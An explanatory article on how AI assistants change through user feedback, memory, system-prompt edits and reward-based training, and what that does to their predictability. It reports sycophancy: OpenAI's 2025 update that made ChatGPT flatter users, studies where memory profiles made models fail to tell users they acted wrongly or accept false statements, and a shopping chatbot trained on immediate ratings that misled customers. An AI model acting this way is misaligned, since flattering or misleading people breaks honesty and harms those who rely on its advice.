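# How AI assistants learn from user feedback after release, and whether it makes them more or less predictable

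## What is user feedback, and how can it change an assistant?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly carries out tasks such as writing code or making purchases. Companies keep changing these products after release, partly in response to the people who use them. User feedback is any signal from users that helps change how an assistant behaves, such as a thumbs-down under an answer, a request to try again, or a conversation that breaks off halfway. Depending on how a company handles it, the same signal can change the assistant for one person or for everyone.

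### Weights, context and training

Every assistant is built around a model, a large network of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and together the weights shape how the model responds to text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on its training examples. Engineers do not choose the weights one by one. Everyone who uses a given model shares the same weights.

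Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of pieces of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not yet behave much like an assistant, so developers teach it to do so in post-training. They may show the model examples of good answers to imitate, a method called supervised fine-tuning, or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training encourages those that score well.

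OpenAI briefly described that second method in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Developers have the model write responses to a prompt. They score the responses, then adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is the reward signal. OpenAI combines several such signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and how much each one counts shapes the resulting model.

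Questions of taste need human judgement, and at first companies hired people to supply it. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors write example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then rank competing answers. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3 itself, which had more than 100 times as many weights. But Ouyang and his co-authors noted that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models, and almost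 all relied on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Ordinary users, by contrast, have their own purposes, follow no guidelines and mostly judge an answer in passing.

During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. They can deploy a checkpoint, train it further, or go back to it if a later version turns out worse.

In the products discussed here, the model's weights do not change during a chat. The context, which is the text the model reads before it answers, differs between conversations. It includes the conversation so far, any notes the product has stored about the user, and the company's standing instructions, called the system prompt. Two people who ask the same model the same question can therefore get different answers. A company can change an assistant a good deal without retraining any model, by changing the system prompt or the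 software around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

### Kinds of feedback, and what each one misses

Explicit feedback is feedback a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a choice of the better of two answers shown side by side. Frik, Bernd and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) and found feedback requests in 32 of them. These products typically offered a two-way vote, often with a short list of ready-made complaints and a comment box. Almost all of the 32 requested feedback on bad answers, while requests for praise were rarer or less detailed. The sample was limited to free, popular services in English. eBay funded the work and employs two of the four authors, though the researchers from outside the company led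 the study and ran its user tests.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes are easy to give but can be hard to interpret. When Frik and colleagues interviewed 13 eBay users, the participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the answer above them or to the whole feature. Some who had to report a serious problem, such as harmful content, skipped the thumbs at first and looked for another way to complain.

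Most people never vote. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied the logs of 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that roughly 0.1% of assistant messages at Meta receive a heart. The hearts cluster in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often send one as a friendly goodbye, so a company that trains on hearts learns mainly from people in those conversations. Votes and hearts don't show whether everyone else was content, annoyed or had already left.

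Implicit feedback is feedback that a company infers from behaviour, such as a user keeping an edit, rephrasing a question or leaving. It covers more people but involves more guesswork. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each follow-up prompt, on the theory that an irritated reply means the previous answer failed. The model detected a mood in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share that received a vote, and the mood was negative in about 7% of all turns. The automatic labels matched human ones in 75% of the cases they checked. They also pointed out that even a correctly identified mood can mislead, because a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

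Even mouse movements give a weak signal of which answer a user prefers. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded crowdworkers' mouse and eye movements as they read answers from language models. A program using these recordings could tell which of two answers a reader preferred 64% of the time, compared with 55% from the text alone and 50% by chance. Reading habits varied widely, though, and some people barely read the answer. The mouse followed the eyes closely only when an answer was long enough to need scrolling.

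A company has to decide which user behaviour counts as a sign of a good reply, and that choice affects how the assistant changes. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) reports an experiment that treated longer conversations as a sign of better replies. Human judges preferred the resulting replies overall, but those replies also tended to be more controversial or unfriendly, possibly because people will stay in a conversation to argue. Signals based on joy or positive sentiment tended to make replies less controversial and friendlier.

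Written corrections give developers more information than a click does. They are explicit feedback in the user's own words, and they often arrive as the next request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", from which a developer can learn that the first plot lacked a label the user wanted. In the 109 conversations annotated for that study, feedback made up more than half of what users wrote in the later turns of long exchanges. The paper classifies all of this feedback as implicit, though, because no one asked the users for a rating.

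In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much such remarks help. They planted errors in good answers, then asked models to improve the answers with and without a user's comment. A large model fixed 96% of the errors with the comment and 86% without it, while a small model fixed 78% with it and 43% without it. The gains on real conversations were similar (from 70% to 89% for the large model), but the automatic scoring of those conversations agreed only weakly with a human check, so the results from planted errors are stronger evidence.

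However, their simulated user always knew what was wrong. One of the planted faults removed a condition from a database command, so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Someone who cannot read database commands would not spot this, so they would not correct it and might well give the answer a thumbs-up.

Some harm appears only after the conversation ends. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, using a language model to play the customers who judged them. One version learned from judgements made right after the conversation, and the other from judgements made once the simulated customer had seen how the purchase turned out. They then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. The shoppers could not see the products' features, so they had to rely on what the chatbot told them.

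Shoppers who used the first version rated it 3.74 out of 5 immediately afterward, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their requirements. The second version's rating went from 3.69 to 3.71, and its regret rate was 23%, compared with 64% for the first. A company that collected only the immediate ratings would have rated the worse chatbot slightly higher.

### One complaint, three routes

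Suppose a user tells an assistant, "your answers are too long". The complaint can take effect in three quite different ways.

In the simplest case, the product saves a note about a user, such as "prefers short answers", and adds it to the context of that user's later conversations. This is per-user adaptation, a change that affects the assistant for only one person. The model's weights stay the same, and other users still get long answers.

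The complaint can also become training data. Together with many others, it feeds a reward signal that favours shorter answers, and reinforcement learning then produces a new checkpoint. This update changes the whole model, so it also affects people who liked the long answers. A bare thumbs-down does not record that length was the problem, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier research in which longer responses often received higher scores, so other ratings may offset a complaint about length. One round of reinforcement learning at Meta took Han and colleagues one to two days on 256 chips, but collecting data, testing and release take longer. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year.

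The company's staff may instead read the complaints and change the product, for example by editing the system prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such an edit from April 2026. A new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, and one remedy was a line in the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. The line limited text between the model's actions to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the change on April 16. Broader tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface, without the Claude Code prompt, were not affected.

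| Route | Whom it affects | How fast it works | Who can inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note in the user's memory | That user | At once, or from the next conversation | The user, if the product displays its notes | Delete the note |
| Training signal for the shared weights | Everyone who uses the new checkpoint | Usually weeks or months, with testing | The developer's staff, mainly by testing behaviour | Restore an earlier checkpoint, and lose the update's other changes |
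| Edit to the system prompt | Everyone who uses that product | Hours, or weeks with testing | Staff can read the line; outsiders can if the company publishes it | Remove the line |

OpenAI used both company-wide routes in April 2025 to undo the update that had made its model flatter users. Staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

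Which route suits a complaint depends on whether other people would share it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That correction is useful for answering this user, but it is a poor reason to give everyone vegan pasta recipes. When they used a model to sort feedback from real conversations, the model classified only 47.9% of the cases as feedback that should apply to all future users asking the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample and agreed with most of the classifications. If that proportion is close to typical, a company that trains on every correction will teach its model many preferences that only some users hold.

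Users can rarely tell how their feedback will be used. In most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined, nothing indicated whether a vote would help retrain the model for everyone or adjust the assistant only for the person who voted. When there was a notice, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, and some products had already sent the vote by then.

### Four senses of "predictable"

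Whether learning from feedback makes assistants more or less predictable depends on what one wants to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key outcomes of using AI, such as performance and safety. Those outcomes need not include the exact wording of an answer. Someone who asks for an original speech wants the sentences to be surprising but still wants to know that the speech will be good. The paper also distinguishes cases by who makes the prediction and how far ahead, from a user with a single question to a company planning its next model. Four senses of predictability matter for assistants that learn from feedback.

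**Repeatability** means that the same version of an assistant gives much the same response to the same input. Assistants often fall short of this because they usually pick words partly at random from a range of likely ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists inconsistent answers to identical inputs as a current weakness of AI systems.

**Stability over time** means that an assistant's behaviour persists from one version or month to the next. The opposite is behavioural drift, where a deployed assistant's responses to the same inputs change over time. Drift can happen without new weights. In the spring of 2026, Claude Code users complained for weeks that the product had got worse, and Anthropic traced the reports to three changes in the software around its models: the word limit, a lower default amount of reasoning before an answer, and a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier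 reasoning in some sessions. Each change affected different users at different times, which made the pattern hard to recognise.

**User foresight** means that a user can tell in advance where the assistant will succeed or fail. An assistant can perform well on average without making this possible. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding, so a passenger with a map can decide when to trust it. For two of the others, a passenger can't predict performance with any simple rule based on the road and the fog.

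*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) defines perceived predictability as how far a user feels able to predict a system's behaviour, which is different from how accurately they can predict it. One crowdworker questioned for the study expected a system to become more predictable with experience. That is reasonable if the system stays the same while the user learns about it. If the system changes, the user may remain just as confident even though their predictions have become less accurate.

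**Developer foresight** means that a developer can tell in advance what a training change will do. OpenAI had difficulty with this in its April 2025 update, whose changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately. The effects of prompt edits are also hard to predict, though on a smaller scale. Anthropic found that a line about word counts in a prompt affected the quality of code.

An assistant can become more predictable in one of these senses and less predictable in another. Suppose the user who complained about length regularly asks for a summary of a rental contract. Before the complaint, the summary might be 150 words one day and 600 the next. With the note in memory, it is about 100 words every time, so its length is more repeatable and the user knows how much reading to expect. But the summary differs from last month's, and the user now has to guess which clauses it will leave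 out. Staff who test the same model without the note won't see any of these changes.

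## How does an assistant adapt to a single user?

The note that shortened one user's contract summaries is a simple example of memory. Memory is text about a person that a product stores outside the model and adds to the context of later conversations.

### From conversation to context

A memory system has to pick facts out of conversations, store them, choose the ones relevant to a new question and give them to the model. Companies publish few details of how their products do this. But *Tailored to you*, by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), includes the instructions that ran the memory of an experimental chatbot that gave people relationship advice over five days.

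After each session, a language model read the transcript and wrote a summary in two parts, one listing facts about the user and the other recounting the conversation. The model was instructed to include fine detail, such as "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" rather than "likes fondue". From the second session on, it merged the old summary and the new transcript into a single new summary. If it left out a fact, that fact would be missing from later sessions unless the user mentioned it again.

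Before the next session, software placed the whole summary in the system prompt. The chatbot also had instructions to use only relevant details, work them in subtly, avoid returning repeatedly to the same one, and not state directly that it had a summary. A participant could get advice shaped by a remark from two days earlier without knowing it.

Years of chats, emails and photos are too much to fit into a context, unlike five days of notes, so a product that draws on them needs a retrieval step to select what the model will read. One common method converts the stored notes and the new question into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and fetches the notes whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Fetching text and adding it to the context is called retrieval-augmented generation. Claude uses it to search past chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s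 chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

Gemini can draw on much more than chats. Gemini 3 can read about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, but according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), one person's emails and photos often exceed that limit many times over. Google addresses this with "context packing", in which the model searches the user's data and condenses what it finds. If someone asks for restaurants near the hotel on their next trip, the model looks for the booking in recent emails, then checks past restaurant reservations for signs of what they like.

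Because an assistant retrieves notes selectively, the same stored fact can affect one conversation and not the next. ChatGPT, for example, looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve a response, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

### Custom instructions and per-user training

Custom instructions are text a user writes to tell the assistant what to know and how to respond. Like memory, they reach the model through its context, but they aren't inferred from conversations and change only when the user edits them. This makes them easier to predict than memory. Memory takes less effort from the user and can pick up preferences the user never thought to write down.

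Researchers have also tried training a separate adapter or reward model for each user. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that runs alongside the shared ones. A company could train one on a single person's ratings and load it only for that person. A user-specific reward model predicts how that person would rate an answer. Software can use these predictions to choose among several drafts, or developers can use them as the reward signal when training an adapter.

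Evidence on methods of personalising an assistant is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kirk and others in which people preferred models fine-tuned on users' preference data to models given user information in a prompt. They also cite a 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and others, in which tailoring arguments to the listener through prompts, fine-tuning or personalised reward models had a small effect compared with other changes, such as using a larger model.

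Trained components would also be harder for a user to check. A user can read a note that says "vegetarian" and delete it, but an adapter is a file of numbers, and removing one preference would probably mean retraining it without the data behind that preference. The memory features that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe for their assistants all work through the context.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

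ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. The model added to the list only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, added a year later, that goes through past chats and writes memories without a request. In mid-2026 OpenAI released a more capable version that revises entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

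According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall in OpenAI's own tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Users can expect ChatGPT to follow their stated preferences more often than before, but not every time.

Claude's memory used to be a summary that Anthropic's software updated every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that in 2026 the company replaced the summary with short files on separate topics, which Claude writes during the chat. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation already includes the new date. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users can change that setting, but Claude does not store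 some information, including government ID numbers and criminal history, even if they ask.

Google says Gemini checks whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with an answer. Connections to apps such as Gmail and Google Photos are off until the user turns them on. Google calls the use of past chats "memory", a name it introduced in *Make the switch* when it began letting people import memories and chat histories from other assistants.

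| Assistant | What it can draw on | What the user can see | How to correct or delete it | How to chat without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps | A summary, and sometimes a list of sources under an answer | Correct the summary, or delete the memory and every source that contains the same fact | Start a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized" |
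| Claude | Topics saved from chats and from tasks run in the cloud, with separate memory for each project | Each saved topic, in full | Edit or delete the topic | Pause memory in settings |
| Gemini | Past chats, the user's instructions and connected Google apps | A memory summary | Correct it in a chat, or manage it in settings | Turn off Personal Intelligence for that chat, where available |

These controls have gaps. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary can omit details and that the list of sources may not show everything that shaped an answer. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact but does not delete its source. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. This is now also true of Claude, although its older system removed deleted conversations from the summary.

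A company can also extend memory to new parts of a product. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* once stated that saved information did not work in Gemini Live, the voice mode. By June 2026, Live could use memories of past chats under the permissions a user had chosen for text, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026). Someone who had set those permissions with typed chats in mind could start hearing personalised answers without changing any settings.

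Data used to adapt an assistant to one user can also help update the model for everyone. If a personal account has "Improve the model for everyone" switched on, OpenAI may train on the user's chats and remembered information. Venkatachary writes that Google trains Gemini on prompts, responses, and the summaries, excerpts and inferences that help produce those responses, but not directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library.

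### The same question from two travellers

OpenAI's announcement shows ChatGPT answering one request with and without memory. The user will be working in Singapore in July, with a few free days at the end, and asks for help planning the trip. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both send this exact request. Ruth has used ChatGPT to plan trips before, and its memory includes that she likes wildlife photography, needs strong air conditioning and prefers quiet dinners. Daniel has just opened his account.

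Daniel gets the answer OpenAI obtained without memory. It starts with the Marina Bay waterfront and dinner at a food hall with more than 80 stalls. The next day covers Chinatown, the mosque and murals of Kampong Glam, and Little India, perhaps with cocktails afterward. On the third day, he can choose from gardens, a beach resort and more food.

Ruth gets the other answer, a plan with a full day at the Mandai wildlife parks, ending with the Night Safari, and breaks from the midday heat. Because she dislikes cramped seating, the assistant recommends restaurants that take reservations, and food halls only at quiet times. It advises her to skip the beach resort unless she particularly wants a beach.

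The request doesn't mention animals or air conditioning. Software found Ruth's notes and added them to the context, and the same weights then produced a different plan. The notes clearly account for much of the difference, because Ruth's preferences appear in her plan as the reasons for it. But some of the difference between any two answers comes from the random choice of words, and OpenAI picked this example to advertise the feature.

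Ruth knows her own tastes, so she could have roughly guessed the plan she would get, but she could not have guessed Daniel's from it. If she tells him that ChatGPT recommends the Night Safari, he may ask the same question and get an answer that doesn't mention it.

Her advantage lasts only while the notes are accurate. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who has returned home to California asks which take-out places are still open. ChatGPT, relying on an outdated memory, suggests places in Singapore.

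### Notes that get in the way

An accurate note can also make an answer worse if the model uses it in the wrong context. Venkatachary lists faults Google knew of when it released the feature in January 2026. Gemini might plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them at home, or suggest heavy metal concerts to someone who bought tickets to one for a brother. It might propose an anniversary dinner after a divorce. Corrections sometimes fail too, so a user who says "I don't usually eat steak" might get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

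*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem, which it calls over-personalisation. The researchers built 1,700 test questions from long records of conversations with 20 people. Some questions were unrelated to the person's interests or only seemed related. Others invited the model to accept a false statement, confirm an event that never happened or take the user's side in a dispute. The largest group contained different questions about one interest, to test whether the answers were repetitive. The researchers tested six models, each without memory and with four different memory systems.

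Every memory system lowered every model's score, by 26.2% to 61.1%. GPT-4o-mini, for example, averaged 83.1 out of 100 without memory, 56.0 with simple retrieval and 40.5 with MemU, a more elaborate system.

Part of that drop follows from the design of the test. A model with no notes on a user can hardly bring up their hobbies at the wrong moment, so it scores almost 100 on unrelated questions. The questions containing false statements are more informative, because a model can accept a falsehood with or without memory. On those, adding simple retrieval lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 81.0 to 38.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.6 to 61.6.

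The causes appear to lie in both retrieval and the model. The memory systems fetched notes even when none were relevant, probably because their designers wanted to avoid missing anything. The models then gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention, on average, as each token of the question. (Attention is a measure of how heavily a model draws on each piece of its context as it writes.)

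Better recall did not solve the problem. With GPT-4o-mini, a system called MEMOS scored higher than simple retrieval on a separate test of remembering facts (77.9 against 48.7) but lower on OP-Bench (41.9 against 56.0). Hu and colleagues also tried filtering and compressing the retrieved notes, which helped somewhat but often reduced useful personalisation.

The results on the repetition questions show that predictable answers can be poor ones. A coffee lover who is always sent to coffee shops can easily predict the next recommendation but learns little from it. The researchers measured variety by converting each answer into an embedding and subtracting the average similarity between pairs of answers from one, so a higher score meant more variety. On a scale of 100, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 71.9 without memory to 54.0 with MemU.

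### Memory profiles and agreement

OP-Bench used ready-made conversations and questions written by a language model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied people's own conversations instead. For about two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an assistant. They sent an average of 90 requests each, on topics from statistics homework to stress.

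The researchers then wrote ten requests for advice, based on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided in all ten cases that the poster had behaved badly. Five models answered each request without any context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile drawn from those conversations. For comparison, the models also answered after reading unrelated conversations of the same length.

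A response counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the responses, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic responses without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
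| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had far more effect than the full conversations it was based on. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, while the conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the personal information. Their study cannot fully separate the two effects, because no model received the instruction with an empty or unrelated profile.

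The two exceptions may have different explanations. Llama 4 Scout may have been bad at writing profiles. It also produced gibberish after reading some of the long conversations, so the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' histories for that model. GPT 5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable with either kind of user context, although it already failed to mention any wrongdoing in 41% of its answers without context. So a model can read a memory profile without becoming more sycophantic, at least on these ten questions.

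Even the unrelated conversations raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Some of what looks like adaptation to a user may therefore be a reaction to a long context of any kind.

The results were different for political questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained government policies with and without access to a student's conversations, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, access to the conversations made no significant difference to the ratings. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved about a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale, compared with when it had inferred nothing.

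The figures show that a model's level of sycophancy can depend heavily on text that a tester never sees. The researchers generated the profiles themselves with a simple method, because companies don't offer their memory features through the interfaces that researchers use. All five models also date from 2025, so the figures don't measure how often ChatGPT or Gemini flatters its users today. Training on users' ratings can also make a model sycophantic before it has any notes to read.

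### Personalisation or familiarity

People's feelings about an assistant can also change as they get used to it, so if users grow fonder of a product after a company adds memory, the company cannot tell how much of the change is due to memory. Akbulut and colleagues designed their five-day study to separate the effect of memory from that of familiarity. They randomly assigned participants to three groups and analysed the results of the 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one attention check. Each day, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing a set topic, such as forgiveness or personal boundaries, with a chatbot. The chatbot carried a summary forward from day to day in one group, had a profile based on a long questionnaire in another, and had no personal information in the control group.

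Participants in the two personalised groups rated their chatbots as much more tailored to them. But in all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over time and found it more competent and useful. These ratings rose by about 0.15 points per session, and the rise was not significantly faster with personalisation. The increase did not depend on memory, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot prove that repeated use was the cause.

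Everyone revealed more personal information as the week went on, but the number of disclosures grew faster in the memory group, by roughly an extra 0.1 per session. People in that group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the other participants did. The researchers treated this analysis as exploratory and did not adjust it for the number of comparisons they made. If the effect is real, an assistant's memory encourages people to give it more to remember, perhaps without noticing.

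After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice. This is surprising for the memory group, because its chatbot had no memories yet. But the chatbot already had instructions on how to personalise, and the researchers think these may explain the gap. Like the results from Jain and colleagues, this suggests that a company could change how an assistant treats its users by rewording a few lines of instructions about memory, without changing the memories.

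The study did not have participants predict what the chatbot would say, so their growing confidence in its competence is not evidence that they became better at predicting its responses. Their confidence rose just as much with the chatbot that had no information about them.

### Predictable to whom?

Memory makes an assistant easier for a user to predict when it stores a lasting preference, the user knows the preference is stored, and the system applies it whenever it is relevant. This can be true of a dietary rule or a preferred length for summaries. Similarly, if Ruth knows that her assistant has stored her dislike of crowded bars and reliably applies it, she can expect a Lisbon itinerary that leaves them out. Users are more likely to know what is in their custom instructions than what is in memory, because they wrote the instructions themselves.

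The benefit shrinks when the notes change in the background or the system retrieves them only some of the time. A summary that the system rewrites automatically may become more accurate over time, but the user may not know what it now contains. Sycophancy is particularly hard for users to foresee. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly knows what they have told the assistant about their job and hobbies, but has no reason to expect that those details could make the assistant less likely to criticise them.

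Outside testers face a harder problem because they usually work through a programming interface or a new account, with no notes about any user. A tester who put the ten Reddit conflicts to Gemini 2.5 Pro without notes would find sycophantic advice 30% of the time. With the students' profiles in the context, the estimated rate was about 75%. Each figure would be correct for its test conditions, but the first would badly mislead a user whose assistant had a profile. For GPT 5.1, the test without notes would have given roughly the right rate both with and without a profile.

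Testers could catch some of these effects by writing profiles for imaginary users, but they cannot cover every combination of facts in real accounts, including any false ones that someone has planted. A user can run a simpler check by asking the same question with and without personalisation, several times each to allow for random variation. Jain and colleagues propose a larger version, in which people try test questions in their own accounts and judge the answers. That would come closest to real use, but another tester could not repeat it exactly, because the notes belong to the participants and may change within a week.

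## How does feedback from many users retrain the model for everyone?

Retraining a model on feedback changes it for everyone, including people who never rated an answer or have switched memory off, whereas a note saved in memory affects only one user. The company logs what users do, filters the logs, converts what remains into scores or examples, trains on them, tests the result and releases it. At each step, engineers make choices that affect what the model learns.

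### From a click to a new checkpoint

Code completion illustrates the early steps well because programmers respond to suggestions all day. The assistant proposes the next few words or lines, and the programmer presses Tab to accept them or keeps typing. The software has to record that response as a yes or a no. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building such a system with open-source tools, counts pressing Tab as acceptance and counts any other edit, or ten seconds without Tab, as rejection. If a programmer spends 15 seconds checking a suggestion before accepting it, this rule records a rejection.

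Filtering feedback can take more work than logging it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a completion model trained at Tencent Cloud on the code that programmers finally left in their files, whether or not they had accepted a suggestion. The software records the text just before and after the cursor. When the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, the software saves the code that is now in between. This is often far more code than one suggestion should contain, so a language model trims it to the next logical unit. Another check removes code with syntax errors, passwords or malicious patterns.

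The team also had to decide what share of the training examples should be empty, meaning that the right suggestion is nothing. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten with code worked best. With more empty examples, the model made too few suggestions.

Over five months, as the team improved these steps, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Acceptance rose by a similar amount among customers outside Tencent, so the model had probably not just learned the habits of the company's own staff. But the code that programmers keep is not always good. *Echo* warns that it may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick fix the programmer means to replace.

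*Echo* trains the model to imitate the code that people kept. Reinforcement learning needs a score instead, and the choice of numbers matters. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they chose a reward for the completion feature of Cursor, a popular code editor. Suppose the model should make a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The simplified reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

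0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

When a suggestion has a 40% chance of being accepted, the average reward for making it is 0.15, so the model does better by making it. At 10%, the average reward is −0.15, so the model does better by staying silent. A smaller penalty for rejection would produce a model that interrupts more often.

Cursor's real formula is more complicated, but it had the intended effect. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if programmers typed about as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

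### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Ouyang and his co-authors trained GPT-3 on rankings of several answers to the same prompt. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, usually with nothing to compare it to. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can train a model directly on such ratings, without a separate reward model.

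Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down count equally, the KTO loss is

loss = E[1 − sigmoid(f × β × (r − z0))].

The symbols have these meanings:

- **E** is the average over all the rated answers in the training data.
- **f** is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- **r** measures how much training has changed the model's chance of giving this answer. It is the natural logarithm of the current model's probability of writing the answer divided by the original model's probability. If nothing has changed, r is 0.
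- **z0** is the reference point, the average value of r for answers the current model would write itself. It shows how far the model as a whole has moved from the original.
- **β** (beta) controls how quickly the loss levels off as r moves away from z0. A value of 0.1 usually works well.
- **sigmoid** turns any number t into a number between 0 and 1, using the formula 1/(1 + e^−t). The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5.

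Suppose r = 5 for an answer, z0 = 2 and β = 0.1. An r of 5 means the model is now about 148 times as likely to write this exact answer as it was originally. For an answer of 100 tokens, that amounts to making each token about 5% more likely. The number inside the sigmoid is 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3 for a thumbs-up and −0.3 for a thumbs-down.

For a thumbs-up, the sigmoid of 0.3 is about 0.57, so the loss is about 0.43. For a thumbs-down, the sigmoid of −0.3 is about 0.43, so the loss is about 0.57. The loss is higher after a thumbs-down because the model has become more likely to give an answer the user disliked. Training reduces the loss by making an answer more likely after a thumbs-up and less likely after a thumbs-down.

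The reference point, z0, keeps the model from making liked answers more likely simply by shifting all of its behaviour. Such a shift raises z0 along with r, so the loss barely improves. To reduce the loss further, the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked answers. When Ethayarajh and his co-authors removed z0, scores on two reasoning tests fell by about four points.

The shape of the sigmoid also affects how much the model learns from surprising ratings. If a user gives a thumbs-down to an answer with r = 50, the loss is 0.99, but the curve is almost flat there, so the rating pushes r down about 30 times less strongly than it would at r = 5. KTO therefore learns little from ratings that strongly contradict what the model has already learned. This helps when the user clicked thumbs-down by mistake, but if the user was right, the model misses a useful correction, a risk that Ethayarajh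 and colleagues acknowledge.

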